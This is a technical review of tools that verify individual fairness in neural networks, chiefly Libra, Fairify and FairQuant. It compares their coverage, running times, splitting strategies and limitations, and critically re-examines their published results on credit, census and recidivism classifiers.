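In all three domains, the time per region rises by a factor of seven to nine, well below 64. Many regions have fewer undetermined neurons than the limit allows, and many combinations turn out to be empty. With intervals, the number of regions falls by a factor of 33, so the run takes less time even though each region takes longer. With the other two domains, the number falls by a factor of less than five, and the run takes longer. A larger U therefore saves time mainly when the pre-analysis is so imprecise that, with a small U, it would cut the input space into thousands of pieces.

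In the experiments on network size, a network with only ten hidden neurons is an extreme case. At U = 10, Libra accepts the entire input space as a single region and finishes in 56 minutes, whichever domain it uses. At U = 8 with DeepPoly, it divides the space into 1,170 regions and needs 8 hours.

### Network size

For these experiments, Urban and colleagues trained five networks on the Adult Census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The networks have 23 inputs, including gender, the sensitive one. L was 0.5 throughout. The next table gives the results for the symbolic domain, which covered at least as much as DeepPoly on all five networks.

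| Hidden neurons | Layers × neurons per layer | U = 4 | U = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 95.14% in 19 min | 100.00% in 56 min |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 72.29% in 24 min | 99.06% in 1 h 14 min |
| 20 | 4 × 5 | 51.01% in 15 min | 89.27%, over 13 h |
| 40 | 4 × 10 | 34.62% in 7 min | 37.19% in 11 h 32 min |
| 45 | 9 × 5 | 41.98% in 10 min | 49.62% in 3 h 23 min |

(The 89.27% is probably too high. When a run timed out during the backward analysis, Libra seems to have counted all the regions that the pre-analysis had accepted, finished or not. One run on the Japanese data reports 100% coverage although it went past 13 hours.)

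Raising U from 4 to 10 increased coverage least for the network with 40 neurons, adding 2.57 percentage points and taking more than 11 additional hours. At U = 4, 767 of the 768 regions Libra completed had only one possible class, so the backward analysis ran on a single region. At U = 10, it ran on 75. Even a limit of ten undetermined neurons is strict for a network of 40, because the other 30 must stay fixed across a box that spans half the range of each continuous input.

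The network with 45 neurons did better at every U despite its size. Urban and colleagues attribute this to its deep, narrow shape, in which fixing one neuron tends to fix more of the neurons in later layers. Only 49 of the 891 completed regions needed an activation pattern, and the other 842 had a single class. They therefore overstate what the patterns did when they say that 14 were enough to cover 41.98% of the network's input space.

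The 37% coverage on a network of 40 neurons may not be near Libra's limit, because the experiment varied only U, and lowering L was a more efficient way to gain coverage on the Japanese data. The experiments on queries, which used L = 0.25, suggest the same for the Adult data. With U = 8, Libra reached 61% coverage on a network with 80 neurons in about ten and a half hours. On another network, with four layers of five neurons, it reached 99.94% in an hour and a half with U at only 2, whereas the analysis of that network's counterpart in the table above timed out at U = 10. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the networks are different.

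No domain is best in every setting. On the Japanese data, DeepPoly always covered at least as much as the symbolic domain, but on the five Adult networks it never covered more in these runs. When Mazzucato and Urban analysed the same five networks again in 2021, DeepPoly did better on the two largest. They suggest that the symbolic domain does better on the smaller ones because DeepPoly's lower bound for an undetermined ReLU can fall below zero, which the true output never does, while the symbolic domain always sets that bound to zero.

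### Narrow groups and networks of up to 1,280 neurons

Urban and colleagues argue that performance depends more on the size of the input space being analyzed than on the size of the network. To test this, they trained four more Adult networks and analyzed them for progressively smaller groups of people. They began with everyone, then added one restriction at a time: aged up to 53.5, white, privately employed, single, and in a blue-collar job. They set U to a tenth of the number of hidden neurons. The table shows three of the six groups, again for the symbolic domain.

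| Hidden neurons | Everyone | White, up to 53.5 | All five restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.94% in 1 h 29 min | 100% in 18 min | 100% in 3 min |
| 80 | 61.39% in 10 h 25 min | 95.48%, over 13 h | 99.96% in 3 min |
| 320 | 24.26% in 9 h 42 min | 88.29% in 1 h 37 min | 99.94% in 4 min |
| 1,280 | no result in 13 h | no result in 13 h | 99.95% in 25 min |

Judging by the last column, network size hardly affects coverage when the group is small enough. But Libra did not run the backward analysis on any region in this table for the two largest networks. Every region it covered there had a single output class, which makes fairness trivial. These certificates are valid, but they show little about how well Libra handles large networks in regions with more than one possible output class.

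This also explains why the middle query finished in under two hours on the 320-neuron network but timed out on the 80-neuron one. The backward analysis was needed for 34 regions of the smaller network and for none of the larger one. If a region of the larger network had contained 32 undetermined neurons, the maximum allowed, the backward analysis might have had to handle more than four billion polyhedra for each class.

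More seriously, the percentages for the narrower groups contradict the results for the whole input space. With intervals, Libra completed no region of the whole space for the 320-neuron network. With the same network and limits, it reportedly covered 25% of the people aged up to 53.5, which is 12.5% of the whole space. Libra makes its first cut in age at 53.5, exactly halfway along the scaled range, so the analysis of the whole space eventually reaches the same small boxes and should have covered them too.

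Another odd result is that, with intervals, coverage for the three narrowest groups is 97.917%, 99.583% and 99.931% in each of the networks with 80, 320 and 1,280 neurons. Results from three different networks would be very unlikely to match to three decimals if these figures measured how the networks behave.

The way Libra restricts a query probably causes both oddities. The user states the restriction as an assumption in the network's program, but Libra seems to still divide the entire input space. It also seems to count any region that contradicts the assumption as completed, because no input in that region can lead to more than one class. For the query about people aged up to 53.5, the top quarter of the age range contradicts the assumption, and this quarter is exactly the 25% that Libra reported.

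If this explanation is right, the missing 0.069% for the narrowest group is a share of the whole input space, not of the group. Urban and colleagues list three races, four types of employment, five marital statuses and six occupations, so the group makes up 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/6 of the space, or about 0.14%. (They give 0.009%, which does not follow from these numbers.) About half of the group would then be undecided, instead of less than a thousandth. Resuming a run with an added assumption would also make the second run report too much coverage.

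The results for everyone and the experiments on budget and network size involve no such assumption. The 100% figures for the 20-neuron network also hold, since Libra excluded nothing in those runs. Narrowing the query there cut the time from an hour and a half to three minutes, which supports Urban and colleagues' argument for small networks. For larger networks, only the table's column for everyone is reliable, and it shows coverage dropping from almost 100% at 20 neurons to 24% at 320.

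### Four cores and twelve

Because the regions are independent, tripling the number of processors should ideally cut the running time to a third. When Urban and colleagues repeated the Japanese credit runs on 4 cores instead of 12, they took on average 2.6 times as long with intervals, 1.6 times as long with the symbolic domain and twice as long with DeepPoly. Urban and colleagues attribute the difference between the domains to the backward analysis, which gains most from extra processors and involves less work when the pre-analysis is precise.

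Individual runs differ much more than these averages suggest. With intervals, L = 0.25 and U = 4, the run took 55 minutes on both 4 and 12 cores, and 58 minutes on 24 virtual processors. About 400 regions reached the backward analysis, but they shared only some 20 activation patterns, and the 2020 version checked regions with the same pattern one after another. With L = 0.125 and U = 10, a similar number of regions had about 95 patterns, and the time fell from 4 hours 46 minutes on 4 cores to 1 hour 40 minutes on 12, almost the ideal factor of three.

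## Libra's 2021 version: returning to excluded regions with wider limits

In the first version of Libra, a region that exceeded the limits stayed excluded until the user started another run. The 2021 version can widen the limits during a run and try the region again. Mazzucato and Urban added this automatic tuning because the best limits depend largely on the network, which makes them hard to choose in advance.

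### How the limits widen

The user sets starting values for U and L, plus a maximum U (Umax) and a minimum L (Lmin). When a region has more than U undetermined neurons and has already shrunk to width L, Libra widens the limits instead of excluding it. By default, it alternates between raising U by one and halving L. It excludes a region only if the region is still too difficult at Umax and Lmin. Users can choose a different pattern, such as raising U several times before each halving of L, or changing both at once.

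Raising U should add almost no computation to the pre-analysis, because Libra has already counted the region's undetermined neurons and only needs to compare that count with the new limit. Halving L lets Libra cut the region again, and each half then needs its own forward pass. In the credit example, setting Umax to 3 is enough for a single run to cover the whole input space.

Tuning is off by default in the *Libra* repository. Unless the user sets Umax and Lmin, they equal the starting limits, so the analysis cannot widen those limits.

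### Full coverage of a 20-neuron network

Mazzucato and Urban tested the tuning on the Adult Census network with four layers of five neurons. The 2020 version had exceeded its 13-hour time limit on this network at L = 0.5 and U = 10.

Libra started from the strictest limits, L = 1 and U = 0, which allow no cuts and no undetermined neurons. Lmin was set to 0 and Umax to 20, so no region could remain excluded, because at U = 20 Libra would accept a region even if all 20 neurons were undetermined. The backward analysis of such a region could involve about a million combinations of neuron states per class. In practice, the limits settled at L = 1/64 and U = 6 with every abstract domain, after six halvings of L and six increases of U, as expected from the alternating rule.

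All runs reached 100% coverage. The table gives running times, averaged over five runs. The last column uses three domains together, as explained below.

| Processors | Intervals | Symbolic | DeepPoly | Combined domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 h 20 min | 7 h 39 min | 7 h 55 min | 6 h 43 min |
| 8 | 10 h 37 min | 4 h 13 min | 4 h 16 min | 3 h 35 min |
| 16 | 6 h 3 min | 2 h 21 min | 2 h 28 min | 2 h 4 min |
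| 32 | 4 h 5 min | 1 h 33 min | 1 h 38 min | 1 h 19 min |
| 64 (virtual) | 3 h 37 min | 1 h 29 min | 1 h 29 min | 1 h 12 min |

Going from 4 to 32 processors makes the runs about five times as fast, where ideal scaling would make them eight times as fast. The last row shows little further speedup because the machine had only 32 physical cores, each of which appeared as two logical cores.

These runs also benefit from the new scheduling, which no longer groups regions by activation pattern. It cut one backward analysis from about 22 minutes to 5.

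### Six days without a result

Mazzucato and Urban then ran Libra directly at the limits where the tuning had settled, L = 1/64 and U = 6. They stopped the run after six days, before it had finished. Six days is more than seven times as long as the slowest tuned run in the table and about 120 times as long as the fastest, but the size of the gap is uncertain because they don't say which domain or how many processors the direct run used.

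They conclude that tuning is essential for scalability but do not explain the difference. A likely reason, though only an inference, is that the two runs divided the input space differently. Avoiding repeated work can't be the reason, because the direct run does not repeat any either.

Only twelve steps separate the starting limits from the final ones. If all regions shared the same limits, the first dozen or so difficult regions would have used up those steps, and the rest of the tuned run would have been identical to a direct run. Presumably, then, each region has its own limits, inherited from the region it was cut from, and only the most difficult regions reach L = 1/64 and U = 6.

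If so, the tuned run sends easier regions to the backward analysis. A direct run at U = 6 accepts any region with six undetermined neurons, however large. Such a region can produce 64 polyhedra for each class, and the fairness test may have to compare 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs. The tuned run would normally have split this region earlier, while its U was still low. If each half then had three undetermined neurons, the two halves together would produce at most 16 polyhedra per class and 128 pairs.

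Cutting further, by lowering L, also increased coverage more than raising U did in other measurements on the same network. With the combined domains and limits of L = 0.5 and U = 3, Libra covered 59% of the input space in 2 minutes. Halving L increased coverage to 87% in 7 minutes, while raising U to 5 increased it to only 68% in 8 minutes.

The random choice of cuts may matter even more. Suppose Libra can cut a region along five inputs, but only a cut along one of them would bring the number of undetermined neurons within the limit. A random cut misses this input four times out of five, and each miss turns one unfinished region into two. The number of unfinished regions therefore grows on average by a factor of 1.6 per round, to about 110 after ten rounds. If L is half the region's width, Libra can cut each input only once (assuming it stops cutting an input at width L), so it must find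 the useful input by the fifth cut, with at most 32 regions. If L is 1/64 and the region has full width, Libra can cut each input six times and so can make far more unhelpful cuts.

The 2020 version, which cut the inputs in turn, fully covered the 20-neuron Japanese credit network with no minimum width, taking between 17 minutes and about six hours. The result fits this explanation, although the network was different.

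Gradual widening does not always reduce computation. Starting from L = 1 and U = 0 on the credit example, the alternating rule ends with three regions and up to 14 polyhedra per class. A direct run at the final limits accepts the whole space as one region with at most 8. The example has only one input to cut, so random choice cannot make the result worse. Counting the regions and their undetermined neurons in both runs on the Adult network would show which effect caused the six-day gap.

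### Combining domains in the pre-analysis

A more precise pre-analysis can also bring excluded regions within the existing limits. The 2021 version adds a domain called Neurify, which is similar to DeepPoly but keeps separate numerical ranges for the upper and lower formulas of each neuron. It also lets users combine domains in a reduced product, in which the domains analyse the network side by side and exchange their numerical bounds at each neuron. Each domain then continues with the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that any of them found. The combined bounds are sound because each domain's bounds are sound.

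A small example shows why this can do better than any one domain. Let x lie between −1 and 2, and let the next layer contain two ReLU neurons that receive

A = ReLU(x) + 0.5 and B = ReLU(x) − x + 0.5.

Both sums are always at least 0.5, so both neurons are always on. The symbolic domain, which replaces ReLU(x) with a new variable between 0 and 2, gives A ≥ 0.5 but only B ≥ −1.5. DeepPoly uses x itself as the lower bound for ReLU(x) here, so the x in B cancels, which gives B ≥ 0.5 but only A ≥ −0.5. Each domain alone leaves one neuron undetermined, but using both shows that both neurons are on, and the tighter bounds carry over into later layers.

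Mazzucato and Urban compared the domains on the five Adult networks from 2020, with L = 0.5 and U = 5. The product domain combines the symbolic domain, DeepPoly and Neurify.

| Hidden neurons | Intervals | Best single domain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.81% in 6 min 32 s | 98.72% in 4 min 52 s (symbolic) | 99.44% in 4 min 40 s |
| 12 | 69.10% in 4 min 53 s | 76.70% in 2 min 27 s (symbolic) | 77.29% in 2 min 30 s |
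| 20 | 41.01% in 4 min 8 s | 56.11% in 9 min 7 s (symbolic) | 68.23% in 8 min 9 s |
| 40 | 0.35% in 1 min 3 s | 41.22% in 10 min 33 s (Neurify) | 51.18% in 38 min 27 s |
| 45 | 1.74% in 50 s | 51.21% in 5 min 14 s (DeepPoly) | 55.53% in 6 min 22 s |

The product has the highest coverage on every network, but the extra time varies. For the 40-neuron network, Mazzucato and Urban report a gain of 12.49 percentage points over DeepPoly, the best domain in the 2020 version, with just over a minute of extra time. The gain over Neurify is 10 points, and the run takes almost four times as long.

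Finer cuts reduce the product's advantage because all the domains become more precise on small regions. On the 20-neuron network, its lead over the best single domain falls from 12 points at L = 0.5 to 3 points at L = 0.25, with U = 5 in both cases. In the full-coverage runs, the product takes about 14% less time than the symbolic domain.

The effect was much larger on a small network that Urban analysed with Airbus. The network predicts whether a landing aircraft risks overrunning the runway, and the analysis checked whether changing only the altitude input could change the prediction. *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow* (Urban, 2025) reports that at L = 0.5 and U = 6, intervals covered 84.4% of the input space in 65 seconds, while the product covered all of it in 2.1 seconds. The product took equally long at U = 2, which suggests that few or no regions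 still needed the backward analysis. Urban still considers the improved method limited to networks with few inputs and hundreds of hidden neurons.

### Why the bias estimates differ

The full-coverage runs all analysed the same network, yet their average estimates of the biased share range from 4.41% to 5.46%. Within any one domain, the averages differ by at most about 0.15 percentage points. Mazzucato and Urban attribute the variation to how Libra happened to divide the input space, which changes the boxes it measures.

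Intervals gave the lowest estimates of the biased share of the input space, between 4.41% and 4.56%, and the product gave the highest, between 5.34% and 5.46%. This is probably because intervals need more cuts, and boxes fit more tightly in the smaller regions that result. The boxes contain all the biased inputs, so every estimate is an upper limit, and the true share is at most 4.41%. Intervals, the least precise pre-analysis, therefore measured the bias more accurately than the product, but took up to three times as long.

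### Restarting with a doubled budget

Without saved results, a user who gets more compute has to start again. The theory of contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance, bounds the time lost by restarting. To make such an algorithm interruptible, Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, proposed running it repeatedly with growing time limits. If each limit is twice the previous one, the longest completed run is always at least about a quarter as long as the total time spent.

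Suppose the runs take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes, when all the time spent on it is lost.

| Length of current run | Total time when it finishes | Longest run completed before that | Ratio just before it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 3 h | 1 h | 3 |
| 4 h | 7 h | 2 h | 3.5 |
| 8 h | 15 h | 4 h | 3.75 |
| 16 h | 31 h | 8 h | 3.875 |

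Someone who had known the deadline could have used almost all of the 31 hours for one run, but the longest completed run took only 8. In general, just before a run of length 2ᵏ⁺¹ finishes, the ratio is

(2ᵏ⁺² − 1) / 2ᵏ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ,

which approaches 4 but never reaches it.

Growing the budget by more or less than a factor of 2 each time makes the worst case worse. *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021) gives the bound b²/(b − 1) for a budget that grows by a factor of b each time. The bound is 4 for b = 2 and 4.5 for b = 1.5 and b = 3. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) cites a proof that no other kind of schedule can have a bound below 4.

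*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes schedules that lower the ratio to 2 if a predicted deadline is exactly right and keep it from exceeding 4 if the prediction is wrong. In the example, such a schedule times the 16-hour run to finish exactly at the predicted deadline. If the deadline comes slightly earlier, the run is lost and the ratio is close to 4 again. The paper also shows that a user who knows only how likely different deadlines are can achieve an average ratio of about 2.77.

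Libra fits this theory only loosely, because its limits are not measured in hours. Raising U by one doubles the largest possible number of polyhedra per region, which resembles doubling the budget. Halving L can double the number of regions for each continuous input, so with three such inputs there can be eight times as many regions. If the running time also grew eightfold, the worst-case ratio would be 64/7, or about 9.

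Libra prints its verdicts as it goes, so an interrupted run still leaves certificates for the regions it has finished, whereas the theory assumes that such a run is worthless.

The theory also compares every schedule with a single run given the right budget from the start. In the six-day experiment, such a run did worse than the gradual one. Starting with narrower limits and widening them can therefore help even a user who already knows the final limits.

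### What resumption saves and what it must store

Perfect resumption repeats no work. Raising the budget from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 takes 16 hours in total, about half the 31 hours needed if each analysis starts over. Resumption saves much more when the budget grows in small steps. Raising it from 1 to 16 hours one hour at a time takes 136 hours with restarts, 8.5 times as long as with resumption.

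Restarting is simpler, since contract algorithms typically need simpler data structures than interruptible ones (*Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, 2020).

For Libra, however, the necessary data is small. For each unfinished region, a resumable version would have to store the box, the current U and L, and whether the next step is to raise U or halve L. A box for a network with 23 inputs takes 46 numbers, so even 100,000 regions would fit in about 40 megabytes. The program would also need the finished boxes with their verdicts, to calculate total coverage and report where the bias is. It would not need the polyhedra, because unfinished regions are independent of finished ones. (Verifiers that also split on neuron states have to save a search tree.)

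The tuned version presumably keeps this information in memory while it runs, but loses it when the process stops.

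## Fairify and FairQuant: time limits per region and splitting on demand

Fairify limits running time directly, unlike Libra, whose two limits do not fix it. In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) gave each region 100 seconds and the whole analysis 30 minutes. They tested the tool on 25 networks, 16 of them from Kaggle, a site where people share machine-learning code. The networks' labels begin with BM, GC or AC, for the Bank Marketing, German Credit and Adult Census datasets.

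### A fixed grid and a solver query

Fairify divides the input space into regions before analysing it. The user sets a maximum size for the range of an input, and Fairify splits every longer range into pieces of that size. Each combination of pieces is a region. A maximum of 100 gives 510 regions for the Bank networks and 201 for the German ones, while a maximum of 10 gives 16,000 for the Adult networks. Fairify then shuffles the regions so that even a short run covers different parts of the space.

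Next, Fairify shrinks the network separately for each region. Like Libra's pre-analysis, it uses interval arithmetic to find the neurons that are off throughout the region, which it can remove without changing any output. A solver then checks the remaining neurons one at a time. It is unclear why the solver would find more, since each check uses only the ranges of the neurons in the previous layer, and interval arithmetic already gives the exact maximum of a weighted sum over such ranges. On average, Fairify removes 96% of the neurons in BM3, which has one wide hidden layer, but only 11% in AC11, which has four layers of ten.

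Fairify passes the smaller network to Z3, an SMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that none exist. The constraints describe two copies of the network that receive the same non-sensitive inputs from the region but different sensitive ones, and they require one output to be above zero and the other below. Any values that satisfy these constraints are a counterexample, and the region is fair if none exist.

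In the worst case, the solver must consider every combination of neuron states in both copies, or 2²ⁿ combinations for n neurons. Removing half the neurons of a 40-neuron network reduces that from 2⁸⁰ to 2⁴⁰. Biswas and Rajan first tried the solver without removing any neurons, and in 30 hours it settled only one of the 25 networks. Dividing the input space without shrinking the network did no better.

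One of Fairify's example regions contains people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week, with narrow ranges for several other inputs. Fairify removed 86% of the neurons for this region, and in 21 seconds it found two people who differ only in race and get different income predictions.

A solver also makes it easy to change the fairness property being checked. Biswas and Rajan tested stricter versions, in which two people still count as similar if, say, their working hours differ slightly. Fairify doesn't split the range of an input that is allowed to differ in this way, because a split could put the two people in different regions.

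### What happens when a region times out

If Z3 has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify removes more neurons, this time without proof. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and records which neurons never switch on. It then removes those with very small values compared with the active neurons in the same layer. Z3 then gets another 100 seconds. If that fails too, Fairify marks the region as unknown and moves on.

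A neuron that stayed off for 1,000 inputs may switch on for another, so the smaller network can differ from the original. A certificate obtained this way therefore covers only the smaller network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the smaller network instead of the original, and they measured no loss of accuracy. But each region has its own smaller network, so a bank would have to look up each applicant's region and run that region's network. The lookup would preserve fairness, since two people who differ only in the sensitive input share a region. Few verdicts depend on this step. Fairify tried it on about 14% of regions and reached a verdict in 19% of those.

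Because of the second attempt, a difficult region can take 200 seconds, so 30 minutes are enough for only nine of them. This happened with AC11, where Fairify attempted nine of the 16,000 regions and settled none.

For the six networks where Fairify had found no counterexample, Biswas and Rajan doubled both time limits and made the regions smaller. The numbers in the table are counts of regions.

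| Network | Hidden neurons | 30 minutes: certified / counterexample / unknown | 60 minutes, smaller regions: certified / counterexample / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM8 | 124 | 16 / 0 / 7 | 37 / 4 / 7 |
| GC5 | 124 | 3 / 0 / 9 | 3 / 0 / 9 |
| AC4 | 200 | 0 / 0 / 8 | 4 / 15 / 5 |
| AC7 | 124 | 7 / 0 / 7 | 15 / 0 / 6 |
| AC11 | 40 | 0 / 0 / 9 | 0 / 0 / 9 |
| AC12 | 45 | 7 / 0 / 9 | 26 / 3 / 6 |

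Doubling the time did not help AC11 or GC5. Both limits doubled, so each difficult region took twice as long, and nine of them again used up nearly the whole hour. AC4 did much better, probably because the regions were smaller rather than because it had more time. Fairify could now remove 92% of AC4's neurons on average, up from 67%, which left far less work for the solver.

Fairify never splits a region that has timed out, even though splitting it would help in the same way. Biswas and Rajan leave it to future work to decide which regions to try first and how much time to give each.

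The grid also makes full coverage slow for easy networks. AC9 has only 12 hidden neurons and needed 2.4 seconds per region, so it covered 741 of the 16,000 regions in half an hour. The whole grid would take about 11 hours at that rate. At AC11's rate, it would take 37 days and might not produce a single certificate.

Resuming such a run should be simple because Fairify outputs a verdict for each region, and the regions stay the same as long as the user keeps the same maximum size. A later run could skip the finished regions. Biswas and Rajan's longer runs used a different grid, so they don't test this.

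In the reported results, Fairify verified 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes. For all 19, this meant finding at least one counterexample, and no network was found to be fair everywhere. The coverage figures count every region with a counterexample as covered. GC3's reported coverage is 100%, with six regions certified and a counterexample in each of the other 195. One unfair pair does not show that a whole region is unfair, so Fairify proved fairness on 3% of GC3's input space and very little about the rest.

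### Splitting only where the bounds fail

FairQuant uses neither a solver nor a fixed grid. It starts with the whole input space as a single region on a stack, a list from which the program always takes the newest item. It then repeats these steps until the stack is empty or time runs out:

1. Take a region off the stack.
2. Fix the sensitive input at its first value, for example female, and bound the network's output over the region. Do the same for the other value.
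3. If both ranges lie above zero, or both below, the region is fair. If one lies above zero and the other below, it is unfair. In all other cases it is undecided.
4. If the region is undecided, halve it along the input with the most influence on the output and put both halves on the stack.
5. If the region is fair or unfair, move its share of the input space from the undecided percentage to the certified or the falsified one.

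The bounds are symbolic intervals, which give each neuron a lower and an upper formula in terms of the network's inputs. Kim and colleagues took this method from ReluVal, an existing robustness verifier. A sensitive input with more than two values needs one pass per value.

FairQuant certifies a region as fair only if everyone in it, from both groups, gets the same decision. Libra checks the same condition before resorting to its exact backward analysis. FairQuant has no such analysis, so if a region contains both people who are approved and people who are refused, FairQuant can make progress only by splitting it, even if gender makes no difference to any of their decisions.

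The certified and falsified shares are lower bounds for two reasons. The computed range contains every output the network produces, so if the range lies above zero, so do the outputs. A region also adds nothing to either share until FairQuant has settled all of it. A region where 99% of the pairs get equal treatment counts as 0% certified until FairQuant has separated out the pairs treated unequally.

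### The hiring example in numbers

Kim and colleagues' hiring network has two hidden neurons:

```
h1 = ReLU( 2·score + 0.5·gender + 1.2·years)
h2 = ReLU(-0.2·score + 0.7·gender + 0.4·years)
output = 0.2·h1 - h2
```

For women, the sum that enters h1 lies between 2 and 16, so h1 is always on. The sum that enters h2 lies between −1 and 1.8, so h2 can be on or off. FairQuant bounds h2's output between two parallel lines, 0.643·s and 0.643·s + 0.643, where s is the incoming sum and 0.643 is 1.8 / 2.8, rounded. The resulting output range for women contains zero, as does the one for men, so FairQuant has to split.

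FairQuant chooses which input to split by estimating how steeply the output can change with each input and multiplying that by the width of the input's range. An extra interview point changes the output by at most 0.6, and the scores span 4 points, which gives 2.4. An extra year of experience changes it by at most 0.24 over a span of 5 years, which gives 1.2. The interview score has the larger product, so FairQuant splits its range into 1 to 3 and 4 to 5.

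This cut certifies the applicants with scores of 4 and 5, who make up 40% of the space. The next cut separates the applicants with a score of 3. For men in this region, the sum that enters h2 lies between 0.1 and 2.1, so the neuron is always on and the output is exactly 1.2 − 0.16·years, which is never below 0.4. For women, the lower bound on the output is 1.0. This certifies six more pairs, another 20% of the space.

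Continuing the loop by hand shows that further cuts would certify the six remaining fair pairs, bringing the certified share to its true value of 80%. Five of the six unequal pairs would end up in falsified regions. The sixth pair is a woman and a man who both scored 1 and have no experience. Her output is 0.4 and his is exactly zero. He gets no offer, because an offer requires an output above zero, but FairQuant's test for a refusal requires an output below zero. This pair would stay undecided however finely FairQuant cut the regions. The falsified share would stop at 16.7%, which is still a valid lower bound on the true 20%.

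### Depth limits of 15 and 20

On real networks, FairQuant needs a limit on how many times it splits a region. It records each region's depth, the number of halvings that produced it, and stops splitting at depth 20, when the region makes up about a millionth of the input space.

From depth 15, where a region is 1/32,768 of the input space, FairQuant also draws up to ten random inputs from each undecided region and compares each with its counterpart in the other group. If the network treats any pair unequally, FairQuant stops splitting that region and leaves it undecided.

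This keeps runs short but leaves many fair inputs uncertified. If 10% of the pairs in a region are unequal, ten random draws have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. FairQuant then abandons the whole region, including the 90% of pairs that are fair.

The rule also makes it almost impossible for FairQuant to falsify a region beyond depth 15. A completely unfair region is half of the larger region it was cut from, so the chance that ten draws from the larger region all miss the unfair half is at most 1 in 1,024. FairQuant therefore nearly always abandons the larger region before it can isolate the unfair half. This probably explains why the falsified share is zero for all 25 networks that Kim and colleagues took from Fairify.

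FairQuant does not store the regions it abandons. The splitting procedure returns nothing for them, so neither half goes back on the stack. At the end, FairQuant reports only three percentages and a count of counterexamples. To use more time, the user has to raise the depth limits and start again.

On the network AC5, FairQuant found 71,012 counterexamples, one for each region it abandoned after sampling. Each region is a box with 13 inputs, described by 26 numbers, so a saved list of them would take up about 15 megabytes. Halving each region once more would create 142,024 new ones to analyse. A tree of halvings with 71,012 end points has at least 142,023 regions, and without the list a fresh run would have to analyse all of these again before reaching the new ones. It would therefore need about twice as many analyses, if not more.

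FairQuant never used more than 8 of its 30 minutes, so the depth limits ended every run. On AC5 it stopped after 4 minutes with 81% of the space undecided. Kim and colleagues expect that higher depth limits would improve the results, but they used 15 and 20 throughout, so their experiments do not show how much an increase would help.

### The comparison on 32 networks

Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with Fairify on Fairify's 25 networks and on seven they trained on Compas, a dataset about reoffending. Fairify does not calculate shares of the input space, so they calculated them from its verdicts. FairQuant certified more of the input space on every network. It found counterexamples on all 32 networks, compared with 20 for Fairify. The table shows certified shares for eight networks.

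| Network | Hidden neurons | Fairify | FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM4 | 300 | 3.72% in 35 min | 87.03% in 71 s |
| BM5 | 32 | 77.25% in 23 min | 96.27% in 1 s |
| GC3 | 9 | 2.98% in 8 min | 58.44% in 7 s |
| GC4 | 10 | 99.00% in 4 min | 99.65% in 0.3 s |
| AC5 | 128 | 0% in 33 min | 19.12% in 4 min |
| AC11 | 40 | 0% in 30 min | 58.01% in 36 s |
| Compas, smallest | 24 | 80.00% in 17 min | 97.27% in 0.01 s |
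| Compas, largest | 10,000 | 0%, out of memory | 97.59% in 1 min 41 s |

The limitation of Fairify's fixed grid is clearest on GC3. Fairify finished 200 of its 201 regions in 8 minutes and found a counterexample in 194 of them. Even if it had certified the last region, the certified share would have been only 3.5%, and more time could not have raised it further on that grid. FairQuant kept splitting regions that contained counterexamples and found that most of the space is fair.

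Kim and colleagues ran the comparison themselves on a computer with two processors and 4 GB of memory, while Biswas and Rajan had used 32 GB. This may be why Fairify ran out of memory on the two largest Compas networks. The difference in hardware had little effect on the smaller networks. Both papers report that Fairify certified 77% of regions for BM5, and for BM2 Biswas and Rajan report 20% while Kim and colleagues report 16%. FairQuant certified 93% of BM2's input space, so running Fairify on a faster computer would not have changed the ranking.

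The large Compas networks are an easier test than their size suggests, because they have only six inputs, one of them race. FairQuant's falsified share on each Compas network is exactly 0.16% times the number of counterexamples, and the two counterexamples that Fairify found on the smallest network count as 0.32%. Each counterexample is therefore 1/625 of the input space, which suggests that there are only about 625 pairs in total. If so, running the network on every pair would give the exact percentages almost immediately, even with 10,000 neurons. FairQuant has not been tested on large networks with many inputs, since the largest network with more than six inputs has 300 neurons.

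Among the other 25 networks, the number of neurons does not predict the certified share well. GC5, with 124 neurons, reached 99.80% in about a second, while GC1, with 50, reached only 32.67%. GC5 may have been easy to certify because it gives nearly everyone the same answer, which would also make it of little use to a lender. It is right in 69% of cases, about as often as a network that rated every applicant a good risk, since 70% of the people in the German data are good risks.

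Kim and colleagues did not run Libra, but five of their networks, AC8 to AC12, have the same layer sizes as Libra's five Adult networks. This allows a rough comparison, although theirs have 13 inputs and Libra's had 23. On the four larger networks, FairQuant certified between 58% and 91% in at most 37 seconds. Libra's combined domains covered between 51% and 77% of their counterparts, including biased parts, in 2 to 39 minutes. On the smallest, which has ten neurons, Libra covered 99% and FairQuant certified only 67%. With so few neurons, Libra can analyse the mixed regions exactly, while FairQuant leaves many of them undecided.

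### Fairness tools since FairQuant

FairQuant's certified shares appear to be the best published for these networks, mainly because later tools measure other things. Most only check whether an unfair pair exists. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise defines individual fairness verification as a search for one pair of similar people with different outcomes.

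*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents HyFair, which replaces Fairify's SMT solver with mixed-integer linear programming. This technique optimises a quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. In HyFair, these variables are 0 or 1 and represent each neuron's state. HyFair found more counterexamples than Fairify on 17 of the 20 Fairify networks tested, and usually found the first one sooner. On AC6 it took 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 139 for Fairify. The paper does not report certified shares.

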